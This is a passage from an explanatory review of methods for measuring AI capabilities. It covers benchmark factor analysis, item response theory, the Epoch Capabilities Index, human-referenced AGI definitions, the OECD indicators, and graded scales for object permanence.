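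Before the analysis, Burnell had labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to test. Most labels matched the factors, but two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor, while a test of social bias and a test of truthfulness loaded on it strongly. The analysis was a useful check on expert judgement because a tester with only the labels would have had no reason to doubt them. The factors also showed that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, effects that an average would have mixed together.

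However, the three-factor model fits the data poorly. It scores 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had only 29 AI models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found much the same three factors.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found only one factor, a general one. His data covered 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 22 tests, most of them multiple-choice exams in school and university subjects. The general factor explained 85 percent of the variance in scores, and adding a second factor raised this only to 87 percent. One factor also explained 85 percent in a separate set of 88 models and 10 tests. In a later version of the study, with 591 models and 12 tests, the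 general factor explained 66 percent, and a weaker factor covered knowledge and reading. The researchers had expected to find four specific abilities beneath the general one, but the data did not support this.

Greg Burnham reached a result in between in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Burnham started with 39 benchmarks, kept those created since 2023, and included only models with at least eight scores. He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that combines tests into weighted sums capturing as much of the variation as possible. The first component, a general one, captured about half the variance. The second was of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring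 models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

These counts conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' factors for comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor above them. Their language-modelling factor rests on tests of predicting text, and Ilić's batteries had no such tests, so that factor could not have appeared in them.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. In a group of children aged 3 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Language models of very different ages and sizes produce the same effect. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Ilić's models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, so part of his general factor may reflect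 how large and well trained each model was.

A strong general factor could appear even without a single underlying ability. In what Burnham calls a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

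The *ADELE technical blog*, on Lexin Zhou's website, treats the conflicting counts as a sign that the conditions for using these methods are not yet met. One condition is a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually works with total scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, works with individual questions, or items. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a system with ability θ passes a question is

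P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, the steepness of the curve. This is the success curve from the demand-based approach with a steepness parameter added, but the difficulty is estimated from results instead of rated. Abilities, difficulties and discriminations all start out unknown, and a program adjusts them together until the predicted chances of success match the actual passes and failures as closely as possible.

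If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a system with an ability of 0 has a 12 percent chance of passing it, and a system with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 38 and 62 percent, and a pass or a failure would be much weaker evidence of which system had answered. Once the program has estimated these values, a tester can also pick the questions most informative about a particular system.

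The multidimensional form gives each system several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each one. With two abilities:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where *d* sets how hard the question is overall. Suppose a question has discriminations of 1.5 for mathematics and 0.5 for reading, and *d* is 1. A system with 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading has an 88 percent chance of passing. A system with 0 in mathematics and 2 in reading has a 50 percent chance, although the average of its two abilities is the same. As in factor analysis, the results alone do not determine what the dimensions are, and the researcher has to interpret them.

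Systems do not all need to take the same tests. Suppose model X has taken tests 1 and 2, model Y has taken tests 2 and 3, and every test has a discrimination of 1. On test 2, X scores 73 percent and Y scores 88 percent, which places X one unit above the test's difficulty and Y two units above it. Y scores 50 percent on test 3, so that test's difficulty equals Y's ability. X's ability is one unit lower, so we can predict that X would score 27 percent on test 3 without having taken it.

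### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this kind of linking to put years of AI progress on one scale. No single benchmark can do this. OpenAI's early GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much more capable. Recent models would all get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

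Results for individual questions are often unpublished, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one large question and a model's score as its chance of passing. They then fitted the two-parameter formula, whose steepness parameter they call the slope, to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fitting takes seconds and used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a complete table.

The resulting numbers are useful for prediction. Ho and colleagues compared them with an independent measure of AI ability, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time people need to do the task. Their capability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in this measure (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks.

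Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are made shallower to match. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to these two. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

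Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own level, but it stops being informative sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. By the formula, a model at that level should score about 91 percent on WeirdML and over 99 percent on ARC-AGI, where its score would be hard to distinguish from that of a model at 184.

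Anthropic has built its own version of the index, which appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The day after publication, the company revised the wording to distinguish its version from the public one. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in an online summary of the card, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public index. Outsiders also have little to check the scores against. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a plot because Anthropic published the scores only in that form.

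Anthropic used these scores when it considered whether AI had begun to automate AI research. The summary's *Overview* reports that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the trend is taken to bend. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers. Because the range is so wide, the index is much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than it is for any particular figure.

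### Capabilities that every system has, or none

The main objection to population-based methods is that they use only differences between systems. If every system has a capability, or none has it, it produces no differences and the analysis can't detect it.

Here are invented scores for four systems on three tests:

| System | Arithmetic | Logic | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 0% |
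| B | 40% | 45% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 65% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Arithmetic and logic correlate almost perfectly, so factor analysis finds one ability behind them. The object permanence test's correlations are undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by the spread of its scores, which is zero. The researcher has to drop the test, as would also happen if all four systems scored 100 percent. If a fifth system is added that scores 60 percent on arithmetic, 65 on logic and 90 on object permanence, the correlation between object permanence and arithmetic becomes 0.20. Object permanence then looks like a largely separate ability, even though systems A to D haven't changed.

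Item response theory has a similar problem. If every system fails a question, a higher difficulty always fits the results a little better than a lower one. For a system with an ability of 0 and a question with a discrimination of 1, the chance of failure is 95 percent at a difficulty of 3 and 99.3 percent at a difficulty of 5. The chance keeps rising with difficulty, so the results alone can't determine a value. The program needs an extra assumption to produce a finite estimate, and that assumption then determines the estimate.

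Ilić removed 38 of the original 60 tests because more than a fifth of the models scored at about chance or worse on them. This was statistically sensible, but it also removed the tests most likely to reveal abilities that only some models had. A measurement layout does not need variation between models, and could give each of the four systems a low level of object permanence.

Researchers can create some of the missing variation. Burnell and colleagues suggest testing versions of a model with a part removed. The memoryless agent that Voudouris and colleagues wrote for the Animal-AI tasks could play a similar role, because its results show which tasks a system can pass without memory. Such additions help with abilities that all current systems share, but not with abilities that no system has yet.

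### Scales that move

Burden and colleagues object that adding new systems can change the estimates for older ones. For example, many analyses set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Three systems with underlying abilities of 1, 2 and 3 then get scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a much stronger system with an ability of 6 joins them, the original three scores become −1.07, −0.53 and 0.

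Anchors solve this particular problem. If the researcher fixes the two weakest systems at 1 and 2, the newcomer scores 6 and the third system stays at 3. Epoch AI's two reference models work this way. Educational testers more often link each new exam's scale to the old ones by including anchor questions, whose difficulty they know from earlier exams. For AI systems, anchor questions stop linking the scales once every new model passes them, and if they leak into training data, new models look more capable than they are. Testers therefore need a chain of overlapping question sets and have to keep replacing the oldest.

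Anchors do not help when new benchmarks change the relative positions of systems. Suppose model X scores 80 percent in mathematics and 50 percent in coding, while model Y scores 50 and 80. If both benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the best single capability value for each model is 0.62, which predicts its average score of 65 percent. If somebody splits the coding benchmark into two similar halves and counts each separately, X drops to 0.41 and Y rises to 0.85. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that results for individual questions would be a better basis.

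Real models differ in this way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Claude led 167 to 164. Including more coding benchmarks might have changed the overall order. The set of benchmarks does change. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced seven additions in July 2026. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results.

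Technical choices can also move the scores. Epoch AI's current formula cannot handle a benchmark score of 100 percent, so the organisation lowers it to 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the curve, a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would place it only 22 points above. Results on other benchmarks pull the estimate back, but less so for a model that gets nearly everything right on most of them.

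The estimates are much steadier over longer periods. When Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units per year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and a measure from a different set of benchmarks, over 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, retests its first hypothesis with two other capability scales in place of the ECI, and the result has the same direction on both.

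The correlation of 0.95 is high partly because the models span a wide range of ages, which also raises the correlations between benchmarks. It is good evidence that the index can distinguish a 2024 model from a 2026 one, but much weaker evidence that a two-point gap between rivals released in the same season is meaningful. To compare such rivals, a buyer would do better to look at the separate scores for mathematics and coding.

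## The case for human abilities and human performance as the yardstick

A score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a model compares with other models, but a minister or manager can't tell from it whether the model can do what an employee can. A third group of researchers therefore takes its list of abilities from psychology and uses human performance as the standard.

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing people and working out which results correlate, so anyone designing a test for AI can draw on their findings and a large stock of existing tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Most readers and policymakers also care most about how AI compares with people, and human abilities change slowly. Under a population-based method, a new AI model can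 shift the scores of older ones, but it can't change how well a sample of adults did on a memory test.

A human standard also exposes weaknesses that all AI systems share, which factor analysis can't detect. If every system fails a test that nearly all adults pass, the tester can see that the systems lack something.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The usual classification of human cognitive abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is a three-layer hierarchy derived from a century of factor analysis, with general intelligence at the top. Below that are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing. The bottom layer has over 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering which items went together. *A minimal dynamical model of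 human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch.

### A percentage of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including McGrew, use CHC to define "artificial general intelligence", a term with many competing meanings. They count an AI system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They point out that almost all major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly.

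"A Definition of AGI" covers ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and leaves out physical ones such as movement and touch. Each ability is divided into smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. To test long-term memory storage, a tester might ask the system how a story it read yesterday ended.

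The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system with the best materials available and grade it by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals. Readers can decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
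| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are out of date. By August 2026 much stronger models had appeared, but the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, estimates a 50 percent chance that a system will score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain the reasoning behind this forecast in an essay.

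### Same total, opposite profiles

Because the total is an average, a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. Here are three invented systems:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory | 90% each | 10% each | 50% each |
| Memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | 10% each | 90% each | 50% each |
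| Equal-weight total | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 30% | 50% |

System A could draft a good contract but would forget the client by the next day, while System B would remember the client's face and voice but couldn't draft the contract. No employer would treat them as interchangeable, yet both are "halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so testers should publish the whole profile along with the total.

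Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises imbalance. It uses the generalised mean of the *n* domain scores *s*:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls further, the lowest scores matter more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score drops from 58 percent in the first version of the definition to 24 percent, and GPT-4's drops from 27 percent to 7 percent.

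These lower figures depend partly on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. The published geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5 is consistent with a replacement of one millionth of full marks. A thousandth would have given about 31 percent, and a trillionth about 4 percent. Fourati notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 10 and 18 percent. That could easily be a coincidence, since there is no particular reason for an average over ten domains to match the score on one reasoning test.

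The geometric mean distinguishes System C, whose scores are even across domains, from the other two. But Systems A and B remain tied, as they would under any formula that treats all domains alike, so readers can distinguish them only by comparing their profiles.

The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses CHC for a different score, in which sensorimotor ability counts for half, so a system with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensorimotor ability would get 50 percent. The total also depends on how a list divides abilities. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, though later versions of CHC separate them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 percent.

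### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's framework, presented in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not use a total score. It draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Ryan Burnell also led the earlier work on agent characteristic grids and on the three factors in language models' scores.

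The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and in how hard people find them. The tasks should be private, so that the system has not seen them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and systems get the same instructions and the same tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

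Comparing a system with people can change what its score means. Suppose a system gets 90 percent on some simple attention tasks. If four out of five adults score higher, that is a weakness, even though 90 percent would look strong in a table of benchmark results. The share of people who outscore the system depends on whom the testers recruit. A sample of professors would make the same system look worse on many tasks.

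Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it may be a different half each time. If a system were only just above the median on everything and the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score below it on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, which makes the share larger. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven. Equally few people would be above the median on everything, so this standard is much more demanding than it sounds.

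The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics on private tests to fill them. They also say researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance. Until then, a low percentile is a reason to investigate a system, but not enough to predict which jobs it will do badly.

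### The OECD's expert ratings

For some abilities that matter at work, nobody has a good test that both people and machines can take, so the OECD uses expert judgement instead. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine human abilities. Three involve the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (combined with critical thinking) and knowledge (combined with learning and memory).

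Each ability has a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 2 robot can handle objects in a controlled setting with little clutter. At level 3, it can handle moderate clutter, changing surroundings, and objects of varying shape, size and weight.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped to develop the scales. The group used results from benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems where these existed, and their own judgement elsewhere. Twenty-five researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some assessing the whole framework and others the scale in their own field.

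The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for four abilities (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 for the other five. The experts considered language a borderline case. They put large language models at level 3 despite their invented facts and poor analytical reasoning because the models met most of the other requirements.

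That decision follows the overview's rule that a system needs "most aspects" of a level. The chapter on constructing the framework requires all of them, which would presumably have left language at level 2. The scales also differ on when AI should overcome hallucination, or making up information. On the knowledge scale this happens at level 5, but critical evaluation of knowledge already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales and wants to clarify the human baseline, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

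The nine ratings also draw on more than one system. The level 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, while language models typically reached only level 2. A policymaker who read the nine ratings as the profile of a chatbot would overestimate its creativity and credit it with the abilities of robotic hands.

The OECD argues that human abilities provide a stable standard while AI changes quickly, but the ratings of AI still have to be kept current. *From PISA to AI* promised an update in early 2026. In June 2026 the project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition of the ratings. It also presented *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which compares AI's levels with what different occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap is smallest for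 office and administrative support, and that the OECD does not intend the measure as a forecast of job losses.

### Whether machine abilities divide up in the same way

CHC summarises how people differ. A psychologist can use a few puzzles to draw conclusions about someone's reasoning in general because people who do well on one such puzzle tend to do well on others. Machines need not follow the same pattern. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that would lead a doctor to suspect brain damage in a person.

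The pattern among machines can also change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that one component accounted for 92 percent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64 percent when the comparison included models that reason before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to reveal the structure of machine abilities, but the drop shows that a new kind of model can quickly change a pattern that had seemed stable.

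The same work reports that language models' scores on human psychological questionnaires did not predict how the models ranked in their behaviour. For sexism and racism, the two rankings were inversely related. These results are weaker evidence against tests of ability, because a model can misreport an attitude more easily than it can fake a correct answer.

Burnell and colleagues reply that they are offering a practical starting point. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities that people lack. Some AI systems can already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. The faculties they propose describe what a system can achieve, whatever mechanism it uses.

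There is a good case for using human abilities as a checklist. If a job requires planning, it is worth testing whether a system can plan, regardless of how its abilities relate to one another. The case for giving each faculty a single score is weaker. An average over many memory tasks is informative only if systems that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and testers would have to check this for machines.

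### Skills that human tests take for granted

When a psychologist reads out digits and asks an adult to repeat them backwards, a failure usually suggests limited working memory. The psychologist can assume the person heard the digits, understood the request and tried to comply. The Animal-AI battery includes control tasks to check such basic skills, but tests for people often have no such controls.

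In *A Definition of AGI*, missing basic skills lower several scores at once. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it scored zero on vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use pictures or sounds. Those parts of the test account for 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, and these 12 points reflect the new ability to process images and sound at least as much as better thinking. GPT-4 also did not get the point for recognising letters, because language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters.

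Speed is another example. GPT-5 earned only three of the ten points for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but leave it out of their ten faculties, because speed also depends on hardware and network connections.

The two groups disagree more deeply about tools. To Hendrycks and colleagues, a search engine or a very long text window that holds everything the system needs to remember is a "contortion" that hides a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this can defeat the purpose of a test, since questions about history no longer measure a system's memory if it can look up the events online. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. Testing the whole system is right for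 someone choosing a product, but a second test without tools is worthwhile for someone trying to find out why the system fails.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with human performance.

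*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that *A Definition of AGI* does not say whether a system qualifies if it shows an ability only when someone prompts it.

### Familiar tests

Many psychological tests have been in print for decades, and a language model's training data may include the questions, the answers and advice on how to do well. One task in *A Definition of AGI* is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to discover an unstated sorting rule. A model that recognises the test can draw the likely rules from its training data instead of working them out during the task.

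Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but different ones. They also say that solving a particular dataset is usually not enough to earn the points, because the definition describes the task in general. Changing the questions makes cheating by memory harder, but it undermines one of the main attractions of established tests, their published norms. These show how people did on the original questions, and may no longer apply because the new questions may be easier or harder.

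Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by giving private tasks to a new sample of people. They argue that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their method is slower and more expensive than reusing published tests, and the tasks have to stay secret. If a task leaks, the testers have to replace it and recruit more people to try the new one.

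## Whether a capability can be placed on an ordered scale

Testers usually give an AI system a level when they compare it with people, other systems or the demands of a task. The level is informative only if a higher level means more of the capability. This is hard to establish for object permanence, because cognitive scientists mostly treat it as all or nothing and it is unclear what makes a task require more of it.

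The success curve also requires equal steps between levels, so the step from level 1 to level 2 must be as large as the one from level 3 to level 4. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence about the order of the levels but very little about the size of the steps.

### Stages in infancy

Developmental psychology offers the best reason to think that object permanence comes in more than two levels. Jean Piaget watched his own children search for hidden toys and divided their progress over the first two years into six stages. Very young infants lose interest when a toy disappears. Later they pull out a partly covered toy but do not search for a fully covered one. From about eight months they find a fully covered toy but make the A-not-B error, searching again in place A, where they have found the toy several times, even though they have just watched somebody hide it in place B. From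 about twelve months they can follow a toy when they see it moved. From about eighteen months they can also work out moves they cannot see, as when an adult carries the toy under a cloth in a closed hand and leaves it there.

Ina Uzgiris and J. McVicker Hunt turned Piaget's observations into a test. Their book *Assessment in Infancy* (1975) contains several scales, which they described as ordinal. The object permanence scale has more than a dozen steps, from following a moving object with the eyes to finding a toy that has been moved several times out of sight.

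Researchers can test whether steps form an ordered scale by checking that anyone who passes a harder step also passes the easier ones. With four steps, there are 16 possible patterns of passes and failures, and only five fit the order. If many infants pass the fourth step and fail the second, the steps are not levels of a single ability.

A good result can easily happen by accident, though. Suppose that 95 percent of infants pass one step, 5 percent pass another, and passing one is unrelated to passing the other. Only one infant in 400 would pass the hard step and fail the easy one. If the pass rates were 60 and 40 percent, the figure would be 16 percent. Steps of similar difficulty are therefore the most informative test.

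Uzgiris and Hunt found that infants' results stayed close to the expected order. Later experiments made it less clear what the steps measure. In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed infants a screen that rotated like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood. This suggests that they expected the box to still be there, months before the age at which, by Piaget's account, infants search for a covered toy. Critics have proposed simpler explanations for the longer looking. If the original interpretation is right, some of Piaget's steps measure the ability to plan a reach more than object permanence.

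Adele Diamond's *Development of the Ability to Use Recall to Guide Action* (1985) followed infants through the second half of their first year and varied the delay before they could search for a hidden object. The delay needed to produce the A-not-B error grew by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten at twelve months. Changing the delay by a few seconds could therefore change which stage an infant appeared to be in. This supports a graded scale, but the scale may measure memory or the ability to resist repeating an earlier reach.

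Animals do not always go through the same steps as humans. Bettina Pollok, Helmut Prior and Onur Güntürkün reported in *Development of Object Permanence in Food-Storing Magpies* (2000) that young magpies learned to find fully hidden objects without a period of A-not-B errors. This is consistent with the order, but a step that separates younger from older infants does not separate magpies. Emma Collier-Baker, Joanne Davis and Thomas Suddendorf showed in *Do Dogs Understand Invisible Displacement?* (2004) that dogs passed tests with unseen moves, which are near the top of the scale, only when the container used to move the toy ended up next to the right box. The dogs were probably using the container's position as a cue. Passing a hard step is therefore weak evidence of a high level until the tester has ruled out shortcuts such as this one or that of the "fraudster" agents, which go to where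 they last saw the reward.

### Seconds and hiding places

Burden and colleagues avoid stages by using physical units. In their layout for the object permanence battery, memory is measured in seconds, as is the time a reward is out of sight, which runs from 0 to 4 seconds. Object permanence is measured in seconds multiplied by hiding places and runs from 0 to 48.4. That maximum is 11 places times 4.4 seconds, the top of the memory scale.

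The paper describes the demand in two ways. In the main text, it is the number of places times the time hidden. In the appendix, it is the number of places times 4, the longest time in the battery. When something hides the reward, the appendix formula comes to:

object permanence performance = memory performance × σ(object permanence ability − 4 × places)

On this version, the actual time hidden affects only memory, and the object permanence scale in effect just counts hiding places. The formula also predicts that the chance of success drops very steeply as hiding places are added. Leaving memory aside, an agent with an ability of 20 has a 98 percent chance of success with four places, 50 percent with five and 2 percent with six. Few real agents are likely to decline so suddenly. The drop is this steep because of the unit chosen for the scale, and switching from metres to centimetres in a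 test of distance would have the same effect.

The main-text version raises the question of whether the product puts tasks in the right order. Eight places for one second and two places for four seconds both give a demand of 8. But an agent that guesses will be right one time in eight in the first case and half the time in the second, and the layout makes no allowance for guessing. Other pairs change order if the tester combines the same two numbers differently:

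| | Four seconds, three places | Two seconds, seven places |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds × places | 12 | 14 (harder) |
| 3 × seconds + places | 15 (harder) | 13 |

Under both rules, more time and more places make a task harder. The rules differ in how much extra time adds the same difficulty as an extra place, and this can't be determined from physical units.

Evidence from infants supports one of the two factors in the product. Diamond's results show that longer delays make searching harder. But when Henry Wellman, David Cross and Karen Bartsch combined the results of many A-not-B experiments in *Infant Search and Object Permanence* (1986), they found that infants searched correctly more often when there were more hiding places. This may not apply to the battery's tasks, which do not first train an agent to go to place A, but it does show that adding places doesn't always make a search harder.

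The choice of unit also affects how the tester interprets failures. One invented agent in the blind test did worse when the reward had more possible hiding places. Its designers had given it a weakness in visual search, but the layout estimated its object permanence at 36, well short of the maximum. Burden and colleagues call this inference plausible. It follows from their decision to count keeping track of many places as part of object permanence.

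A better approach would be to let the results set the exchange rate. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a tester could use

demand = *a* × log(seconds) + *b* × log(places)

and estimate *a* and *b*. The product rule is the special case in which they are equal. A simple check is to compare tasks with one second and eight places, two seconds and four places, and four seconds and two places. After correction for guessing, and with memory good enough not to matter, success rates should be about the same on all of them. If they differ widely, the product is the wrong measure.

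Even a correct order would not determine the size of the steps between levels. Two seconds is twice as long as one, but waiting two seconds does not necessarily require twice as much of an agent.

### Written levels from 0 to 5+

Most of the demands that written questions place on a system have no physical unit, so Zhou and colleagues describe the levels in words, as the OECD does for its indicators, and add three example questions for each level. One of their illustrations is a well-known puzzle in which Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is not looking. To say where Sally will search, a system must recognise that she now has a false belief about where the marble is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

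The levels are tied to the number of people who could answer, to keep the steps comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*. The knowledge scales were also designed with stages of education in mind.

| Level | Label | People who can answer | Stage of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No demand | None |
| 1 | Very low | Nearly everyone | Elementary school |
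| 2 | Low | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | Intermediate | 1 in 100 | High school |
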